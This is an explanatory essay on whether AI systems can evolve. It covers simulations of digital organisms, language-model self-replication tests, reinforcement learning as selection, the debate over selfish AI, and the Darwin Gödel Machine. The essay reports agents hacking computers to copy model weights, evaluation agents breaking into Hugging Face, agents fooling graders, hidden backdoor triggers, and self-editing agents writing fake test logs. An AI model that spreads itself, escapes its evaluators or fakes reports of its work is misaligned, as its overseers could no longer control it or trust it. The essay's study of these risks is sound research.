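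The world is a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares containing water, energy and biomass, which stands for the material of living bodies. Agents can move, eat, attack, rest or reproduce. Every action uses water and energy, and agents eventually die of old age. To reproduce, an agent must have collected enough biomass to give some to its child. The simulator then copies the parent's weights, adds a little random noise and places the child behind the parent. Biomass is never created or destroyed, so agents can have more offspring only by taking biomass from the land or from one another.

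In one run on a map with a beach, agents wandered out of the water, couldn't find their way back and died. Their bodies left biomass on land, so the water could support fewer and fewer agents, and the last one died after about 185,000 steps. In another run, the agents had a compass, and after about 150,000 steps some of them were going back and forth between the sea and the biomass on land. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach of biomass.

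This behaviour evolved in every run with compasses when the world measured at least 256 by 256 squares, but less reliably in smaller worlds. Compass agents evolved it in all four runs on maps with an island, but in only two of the four runs on maps with a lake, and died out in the other two. The researchers suggest that walking straight east or west always leads off an island to water, whereas no equally simple rule leads to a lake.

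In other experiments, agents that could see nearby squares moved less and ate more, and about 75% of their attacks killed the target. Agents without vision sometimes killed at high rates, but their results varied much more. Large populations helped in all these experiments because an early accident was less likely to wipe out the whole population.

After clearing the beach, the compass agents gathered around the edges of the map, and their population stayed largely stable until the run ended at 2 million steps. Their most striking new behaviour had therefore appeared in the first tenth of the run. The agents had no memory, which must have limited what they could do next. Walsman hopes larger worlds will produce behaviour like that of octopuses or birds, but he does not present the method as a new way to engineer AI in the near term.

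### A grid of networks that copy their neighbours

An even simpler design has neither food nor rewards. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) gave every living cell in a grid its own neural network of only 44 parameters. The network calculates the cell's next state, including whether it stays alive, from the states of the cell and its eight neighbours. An empty cell can come to life only by inheriting the network of a living neighbour, with random changes to some of the weights. Living cells sometimes replace their own network in the same way. Cells compete for space, and a cell dies if its network's output is too low.

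The researchers tried 24 combinations of settings on grids of 200 by 200 cells, running each combination five times for 1,000 generations. The population survived in all five runs for 20 of the combinations. The other four all gave cells a lifespan of only four generations and a 50% chance per generation of replacing their network. Populations survived with either a longer lifespan or less frequent replacement. Successful networks in the four failed combinations apparently did not last long enough to seed new cells.

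Jain and colleagues describe the changes they saw as drift, because their networks had nothing to improve at except staying alive. When cells had no maximum age, the grid filled up, few cells died, and the number of distinct genomes rose and then fell. Limited lifespans kept freeing space, which helped preserve a variety of lineages. In smaller runs with a high mutation rate, the population contained many different genomes but one type of cell state dominated the grid, so more genomes did not mean more kinds of visible behaviour.

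### Language models as digital organisms

Hintze applied the same ideas to language models and compared five ways in which one could reproduce.

| What the child gets | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the weights | None | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| A program that trains the child from scratch | Errors when the parent writes out the program | Reproduces and evolves |
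| Weights that the parent's program copies and alters | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating or improves only a little |
| A program, plus lessons from text the parent generates | Errors in the parent's output | Gets the program almost intact but only part of the knowledge |
| Weights, further trained on an inherited collection of texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

In the second row, a small language model writes out a program. A sealed environment runs the program, which trains a new model to write out the same program. The program serves as von Neumann's tape because the environment runs it and the child learns to copy it. In the first version, almost every byte was essential code, and every mutation in the test was lethal. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores. A mutation changed "ever" to "evs." in one comment, and all 20 of the mutant's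 children inherited the change.

To give selection something to work on, Hintze next built a poor copier whose mutations could change its training settings without breaking the program. A hundred of these models competed in each generation. Each received the same computing budget, and whatever it did not spend on its own training paid for offspring:

offspring = (budget − cost of training) / cost per child, rounded down

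Each model could use 40 trillion operations, and producing a child took 1 trillion. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 children, but on average only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The environment drew the next 100 models at random from all the models' offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of a typical model's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate.

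An earlier experiment by Hintze shows why offspring count only if they can reproduce. The experiment selected parents according to how few resources they used in training. One mutant barely trained and filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

These lineages, too, improved only at what selection rewarded. In one, the models carried rules for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and Hintze selected models by how well those rules worked. The rules became perfect after 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect reproduction, and mutations altered 26 of the facts in 300 steps.

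Altering the weights directly worked much less well. Viable models improved from 50% accuracy on the block game to an average of between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve others survived because, in each, a chance change disabled the line of code that altered the weights. Selection favoured the resulting models because they copied themselves perfectly and their children inherited no new defects. Once these models took over, the populations stopped evolving.

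Hintze also tried the fourth method on Qwen3-0.6B, a real but very small language model. After training on 2 billion tokens from its parent, a child's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks was about a third of the parent's. The training took about two days on a rented data-centre processor. Hintze estimates that producing 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Copying an existing file of weights takes far less computation, so experiments with larger models have mostly used that method.

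### Tests of self-copying by language-model agents

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designed RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills an agent would need to spread on its own. It covers obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on a computer and staying there for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

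The tests assess individual steps in a simplified environment. According to UK AISI, a model that fails some steps probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail at the whole sequence. For example, if four steps each had an independent 80% chance of success, the full sequence would succeed 41% of the time.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models' success rate on UK AISI's replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. According to the institute, the best models in the third quarter of 2025 were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously.

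Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported a more alarming result in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Of the 32 AI systems they tested, 11 could replicate, including some whose models had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), defines success as creating a separate, running AI system with the same functions as the original. A system can meet this definition without finding or paying for a computer, so it can succeed and still fail much of RepliBench.

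"No human intervention" applies only after the test has begun. In the 2024 experiments, researchers built the scaffold and told the agent to replicate. Müller and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence of replication without explicit prompting, which would be more worrying than success at an assigned task. The 11 successes out of 32 measure capability but do not show how often a system would copy itself unasked.

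*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the other study that Müller and colleagues cite, tested a larger part of the process. An agent had to break into a vulnerable computer and start a working copy of a model there, along with its scaffold and prompt. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 6% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, compared with 6% for Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5 from the previous generation. Successful copies could then make copies on other computers.

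However, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were copying Qwen's weights, since their own are not public. In this respect they resembled a virus's host, which makes copies of the virus. The openly available Qwen models are closer to true self-replicators because they can copy their own kind.

Whether a lineage grows depends on how many times each copy tries to replicate as well as how often it succeeds. If each copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves n × p copies on average. The lineage can keep growing only if this number is above one. With a success rate of 33%, each copy would need at least four attempts, and with 6% it would need 17. Real computers may be harder to enter than the ones in a test, and their owners may notice and remove a copy. Nobody has published a comparable success rate for agents spreading outside a controlled test.

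Newer experiments by Anthropic support the same conclusion. The company studied whether models could spread among poorly secured household devices, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report carried by KSL in October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic warned that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected them to spread slowly.

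None of these tests has shown evolution. Exact copies lack heritable variation, but the copies in Air and colleagues' experiment received a prompt and scaffold along with the weights. If agents revised the prompt or scaffold before copying themselves, their copies would inherit the changes, which would supply that variation.

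## Selection by designers and selection by the environment

The average of a trait in a population can rise because individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, or because the copies differ from their parents. In 1970 the American population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects, of which only the first is selection. The equation applies to dogs, bacteria and language models because it does not depend on who or what determines how many copies each individual leaves. The dangers of evolving AI, however, may depend on who or what determines this, and researchers have argued about it since 2023.

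### The Price equation

Each individual has a trait value, z, and a fitness, w, which is the number of copies it leaves. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) gives the equation in a form equivalent to this one:

change in average trait = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average fitness, Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and that of its copies, and E is an average over the parents. The covariance, cov(w, z) = E(w × z) − E(w) × E(z), is positive if individuals with high trait values tend to leave more copies. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures transmission, which is any change in the trait between a parent and its copies.

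Suppose half of a company's agents double-check 20% of their work and the other half double-check 60%, so the average trait value is 0.4. The company makes one new agent from each careless agent and three from each careful one, then retires the originals. Average fitness is 2. E(w × z) is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 2, or 1.0, and E(w) × E(z) is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, so the covariance is 0.2. Dividing by average fitness gives a selection term of 0.1. This matches the rise in the average trait value from 0.4 to 0.5, since one new agent in four has a value of 0.2 and the other three have 0.6.

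If the company also trains every new agent to check more, raising each agent's trait value by 0.05, the transmission term is 0.05 and the average reaches 0.55. Selection accounts for 0.1 of the total rise of 0.15. If the company trained only the copies of careful agents, which make up three-quarters of the new population, the training would add 0.0375 to the average.

Transmission can also work against selection. Copying errors that lowered every new agent's trait by 0.1 would exactly cancel the gain from selection. Steven Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) uses the equation to study such a balance "between selective improvement and transmission decay".

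When gradient descent moved the one-weight network from w = 1 to w = 1.8, all of the change came from transmission, because a population of one has no covariance. In the population of a hundred programs, selection accounted for the entire rise in the share of fast programs from 1/2 to 2/3.

According to *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, Price claimed that his equation exactly and completely described evolutionary change under all conditions. But Lewontin noticed that it cannot predict the future by itself. If the company in the example repeats its procedure without any training, the average rises only from 0.5 to 0.56 in the next generation, because careful agents already make up most of the population. Calculating this rise requires the new share of each type, which can't be calculated from the first generation's covariance alone.

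A positive covariance also does not show that a trait caused the success of the models that have it. Models with permissive licences, for instance, might spread because their developers are famous. Adler (2026), in *From episodes to populations*, calls the equation diagnostic because it can be used to detect selection but does not cause it.

### Is learning a kind of selection?

If the individuals are whole models, training a single model involves no selection. But the individuals could instead be the behaviours that compete inside one model. Reinforcement learning then looks a lot like selection, because each update favours the model's more successful attempts at a task. Pretraining fits the idea less well, because it doesn't try out variants.

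The resemblance is partly mathematical. Biologists model competition with the replicator equation:

growth of a type's share = its current share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some kinds of reinforcement learning follow an equation of this form, with the value of an action as its payoff. Suppose a model solves half of its algebra problems by substitution, which works 60% of the time, and half by guessing, which works 20% of the time. The average success rate is 40%, so if each method's share changes in proportion to its success, substitution's new share is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 75%. The careful agents' share also rose from half to three-quarters because they too did three times as well as their rivals.

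*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. It groups a model's possible attempts into strategies and shows that attempts within a strategy gain and lose probability much as competing variants do. Training can therefore make a correct strategy less likely because it is less general than competing strategies, and the model may eventually stop using it.

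*Select and Improve* (2026) reports experiments that separate two effects of reinforcement learning. Training can select among strategies that a model already has from pretraining, and it can make a strategy work better. Selection was sometimes the more important effect. It didn't always favor a single strategy, because the model could learn to use different strategies for different problems. The two effects correspond roughly to the terms of the Price equation, with strategies as the individuals.

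Betley (2026) proposes a more general unit, the cognitive pattern, in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera's view, pick it up". Betley draws on the behavioral selection model, in which patterns gain or lose influence over the system's behaviour through selection.

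Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

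*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced in about a hundredth of the training, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, could get reinforced in all of it. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore outcompete such tricks even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

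The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

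There are good reasons not to call any of this evolution. Similar equations can describe very different processes. Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence, uses the same arithmetic as the algebra example, but hypotheses do not reproduce. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* warns against reading too much into these correspondences and notes that other common kinds of reinforcement learning do not automatically follow its equation.

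A successful attempt also leaves no offspring. Instead, training changes the weights so that similar attempts become more likely. Because all of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, the update may alter other behaviours too. Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's related view that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

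Adler's model partly answers the objection about offspring. Simple parts A and B join at random. The compound AB lasts for 10 generations, ABAB lasts for 50, and every other combination falls apart immediately. As AB accumulates, two copies of it meet more often and form ABAB, which then accumulates too. Nothing reproduces, and the copies of ABAB have no common ancestor, but the population still shifts towards longer-lasting compounds. If this is selection, behaviours inside an AI model can undergo selection without reproducing.

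Reinforcement learning is selection in a broad sense, with reward as the measure of fitness. It can favour unintended behaviours, including tricks that fool the evaluator. It doesn't favour a behaviour because it gets the model copied, unless copying earns reward. Otherwise, selection for being copied requires some models to leave more copies than others.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Companies discontinue some models and build on others, so models already leave different numbers of copies. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios by who or what does the selecting. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as it does among the programs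 in Tierra.

The definition of a breeder scenario combines control over reproduction with control over selection, but one can exist without the other. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over reproduction, though the people who download the model still choose versions by their own criteria. Another company might keep all its models on its own computers but automatically copy whichever version keeps users talking longest. That company has chosen the criterion but not the traits that satisfy it, which might include flattery.

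Biology also has no sharp line between breeding and natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* notes that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who deliberately select for a trait, then moved to people who change a breed unintentionally by keeping the animals they like best, and finally to nature. The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats arguably fail it, since most choose their own mates.

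In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks notes that the paper describes catastrophe as less likely under breeder-like control. But an evolvable system could still escape and become feral, reproducing without the people who used to control it.

### Darwinian by degrees

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include:

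- how accurately individuals are like their parents after copying;
- whether some parts specialise in reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do;
- whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness;
- how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck.

Populations that score highly on criteria such as reproduction and variation are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. For example, an empire can outgrow its rivals without having offspring in any clear sense, and most computer viruses reproduce but have no source of variation.

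Copying has to be accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich report that DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 letters before proofreading and repair. In animal and plant cells, the final rate is at most about one in 10 billion.

The table applies some of these dimensions to AI models, along with others that Boudry and Friederich consider important.

| Dimension | Paradigm Darwinian case | Most AI models today |
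|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact, apart from deliberate changes |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From a parent model, plus methods, code and data from other lineages |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from light fine-tuning to a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Blind | Largely designed |
| Cause of success | The individual's own traits | The model's traits, but also its developer's prices and marketing |
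| Selection | Nobody plans it | Developers and customers choose |

Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent direction matters most, and that guiding selection matters more than guiding variation. For example, a dog breeder who waits for random mutations still decides what kind of dog results.

The framework improves on simply asking whether AI evolves. However, a population's position in Darwinian space measures how closely it resembles a typical biological population, not how dangerous it is. Tierra's programs are closer to the paradigm than any chatbot, and they are harmless inside their simulated computer. A weapon that an army improves through deliberate selection could kill people, even though it would be a marginal case.

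### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, set off the current dispute. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, because they vary, later systems retain features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between states will weaken designers' control, so natural selection will largely determine which systems spread.
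3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate will probably not make AI systems cooperate with people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish.

Hendrycks illustrates the second step with a story in which companies give their agents goals along with constraints, such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may rarely break the law, but it tends to outperform its rivals because it can do so when that would help. Other companies copy the more successful design. After months or years in which people checking the agents find nothing to correct, companies drop the checks to save money.

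A few careful developers would therefore not be enough, because less careful ones would outcompete them. In a more optimistic scenario, which Hendrycks considers highly improbable, the designers' intentions prevail because they have no competitors. A single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else develops their own.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. An AI system can have such traits without having feelings or a wish to survive. For example, it behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. By this definition, selfish AI could be quite common without being ruthless.

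### Who does the selecting?

Nobody in the dispute relies heavily on denying the first step. Boudry and Friederich accept it, though they add that sharing innovations between lineages makes selection less effective. They mainly object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. In the first step it means any process that satisfies Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding, but the claim about selfishness, they argue, is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

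Dog breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and dogs that attack humans are often killed or kept from breeding. These populations have variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, yet they have become less aggressive. Boudry and Friederich argue that people select AI systems in the same way. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild, and developers have reason to discard systems that deceive people or seek power.

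Hendrycks could reply by pointing to an appendix to his paper, which sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is fair with respect to Lewontin's conditions, but it doesn't help predict which traits will spread, and Boudry and Friederich are right on that point. Hendrycks needs evidence that competition makes people choose systems with harmful traits. This is a factual question about companies and their customers, which the theory of evolution can't answer.

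Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication assumes too much central control. In passages quoted at length in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they point out that anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, and that users, hobbyists and competitors then all select among the results. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after release. A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its models may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability.

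Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from countless decisions by people who had no common plan. He thinks having many breeders makes AI safer, because they want different things and no single type of AI is likely to take over. If criminals breed AI for attacks, he argues, the harm comes from their intentions. He compares this to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes addictive by design, not through blind evolution.

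Much of this exchange is about terminology. Both sides agree that people choose among open models and that some of them want harmful traits. Müller and colleagues call the result an ecology because nobody controls it as a whole, while Boudry calls it breeding because a person makes each choice. An AI system that someone has selected for fraud will behave the same way under either label. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe".

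But there is an underlying factual disagreement about whether many separate choices would push AI in a common direction. Boudry's point about diversity holds for traits on which breeders disagree, such as the size of a dog, but not for traits that nearly all of them want. Most users of AI agents presumably want them to be capable and to need little supervision, so selection by millions of people could push most lineages towards greater autonomy even if nobody intended that.

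Animal breeders can normally stop breeding from a bad line, such as a line of vicious dogs. Open weights also remove this safeguard, because a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

Farmers have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that have no effect on farmers' ability to control them, such as fur colour, the taste of milk or the size of an ear of maize. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because people select it for cognitive ability, and their own advantage in that ability lets them control it. Selecting AI for what people want could therefore gradually undermine their control over it.

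Boudry offers chess engines as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the engines now far surpass the best human players without becoming harder to control. In Boudry's view, a desire for self-preservation or dominance doesn't come with intelligence. Someone has to program it, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess engines refute the claim that greater ability in any field always weakens control, but they are much less informative about agents that write software and use the internet. A chess engine has no representation of its operators, and more skill at chess gives it no new way of affecting them. *The Selfish Machine* likewise says that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and adds that developers will probably have strong incentives to build AI that has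 such awareness.

Developers can lose control of a system even if it has no drive to survive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which one reader of Boudry's later essay described as functional self-preservation. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded instead in its August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. The incident is poor evidence of a survival drive and no evidence of evolution, but it shows that capable agents can get out of their developers' control without either.

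#### Deception

The disagreement about deception is similar. Müller and colleagues wrote that models already show "deceptive competence" and can hide triggers that persist through safety training, which makes it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry replied that models imitate deception because they learned from text by people, who deceive one another. A model in a story about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI would say, just as it will produce declarations of love in a romance. For deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Boudry says the opposite has happened so far, because laboratories retrain models that deceive.

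In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues said that the origin of deception doesn't matter much, because deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. A system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

Boudry then argued that models don't deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes become more common if the trick works. Once a model is in use, deceiving someone has no effect on its future copying.

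This dispute is partly about the word, since a false statement can do the same damage whether or not the speaker has anything to gain. The factual part of Boudry's claim is also too strong. An attempt that fools the evaluator during reinforcement learning earns reward, so training makes similar attempts more likely. Such feedback shaped the behaviour of Cursor's coding agent, which learned to make broken tool calls to escape a penalty. A company may also be more likely to release a version that appears safe in tests, and to build the next version from it. Deception can therefore be an advantage if it goes unnoticed, although it is usually a disadvantage if laboratories discover it.

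#### Judging by behaviour alone

Müller and colleagues warn that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what they do rather than how they work inside. Behavioral tests are bad at revealing rare failures. Boudry agrees but notes that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

The comparison with dogs probably understates the risk, because a dog with a rare defect can bite only the people near it, while every copy of a model has the same defect. Testing can easily miss such a defect. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

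### What if some systems went feral?

The two sides mostly agree about the dangers of blind selection. Boudry even thinks AI systems are likely to end up reproducing in the wild, through accident or malice. He also accepts Müller and colleagues' argument that incomplete control would make matters worse. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. In the same way, a programme that deleted 99% of feral AI systems would leave a population descended from those hardest to find.

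They disagree about how such a contest would end. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Defenders would have their own AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He acknowledges that humans drove several large species to extinction, but says those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI.

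The history of malware shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers that evolve. Most computer viruses have no source of heritable variation, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note in their list of marginal cases, and even the viruses that alter their own code usually do so only to disguise themselves. People write most of the real improvements. Müller and colleagues have no better precedent for their prediction, because nobody has yet seen AI evolve in the wild.

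### Caution under uncertainty

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he called the original paper's assessment of how near the danger is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied by invoking the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They wrote that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. They added that they and the AI safety expert Hendrycks had reached "converging" intuitions.

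Müller and colleagues cite Hendrycks's paper in support of their argument, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

Boudry objects that people who apply the precautionary principle weigh the risks of a new technology but not the harm of going without it. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule that applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

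His criticism is stronger against Müller and colleagues' own rule than against the declaration they quote. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so anyone applying it has to consider costs. Their rule, which is to prepare for the worst case that any expert finds credible, has no such limit and requires the same preparation whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a million.

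Boudry took Müller and colleagues' phrase about a possible "Wuhan moment" as a claim that AI was as close to disaster as a virus with a long evolutionary history. They replied that they were making a point about precaution, because the routes by which new diseases reach people were known before COVID-19 and stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all those routes in advance, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

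Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would have few drawbacks because few people have a legitimate use for one, but they disagree more about how much else to restrict. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper calls for centralised and complete human control over the reproduction of AI. Taken literally, that would end the publication of open weights. Its drawbacks would therefore be far greater than the ban's, and the case for it depends much more on how likely one thinks the ecosystem scenario is.

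## Agents that rewrite their own code as a test case

Müller and colleagues argue that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing population of coding agents that edit their own source code. The system is one of the existing systems closest to evolvable AI, and several groups have since built variations on it.

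The name combines Darwin with the Gödel machine, an older idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Goedel Machines* shows that such rewrites would be globally optimal, within the limits of what mathematics can prove. In practice, nobody can prove that a new search tool will make a coding agent better, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

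### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A run starts with a single agent. Its language model stays frozen throughout, and the rest of the agent is Python code that it can edit. At first it has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. An outside program then repeats five steps until it has produced 80 new agents:

1. *Draw a parent.* The program picks an agent at random from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. Some agents have better odds than others.
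2. *Find a weakness.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. *Edit the code.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the edited version is the child.
4. *Test the child.* The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it tries 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents go on to 200 in total.
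5. *Keep or discard it.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

A bad score therefore doesn't remove an agent, but it does make the agent a less likely parent. The odds depend on a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while another solves 40% and has none. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.27, so the program is 2.7 times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This weighting spreads the editing over many lineages. That proved useful in the main run, where the lineage leading to the best agent included two children that scored lower than their parents and would have been discarded by a program that kept only improvements.

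### What 80 edits achieved

The main test was SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. On a subset of up to 200 tasks, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. The other test, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks that the program used to choose parents, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of 225. The full-set score is the better measure of general ability because most of its tasks had no influence on the run.

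The edits were ordinary software engineering. One child agent replaced its tool for overwriting whole files with a tool that swaps a particular piece of text, and many later agents descended from that agent. Other agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system disabled.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
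|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Almost two-thirds of the gain on SWE-bench came without any improvement in the agent doing the editing, since the first agent could produce modified versions of itself that scored 39%. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 percentage points. Without the archive, scores hardly improved, because one bad edit harmed every later version.

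These comparisons are inexact because the full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The SWE-bench figure also comes from only one run. The Polyglot result is better supported, with three runs averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot using OpenAI's o3-mini had a much smaller advantage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% to the original's 35.6%, a difference of about three tasks in 225. This suggests that many of its edits made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues count this result as evidence of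 generality too.

### Raising the score without doing the task

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes agents that wrote fake logs of tests they had never run. The logs then became part of the agents' context, and the agents continued as if their code had passed.

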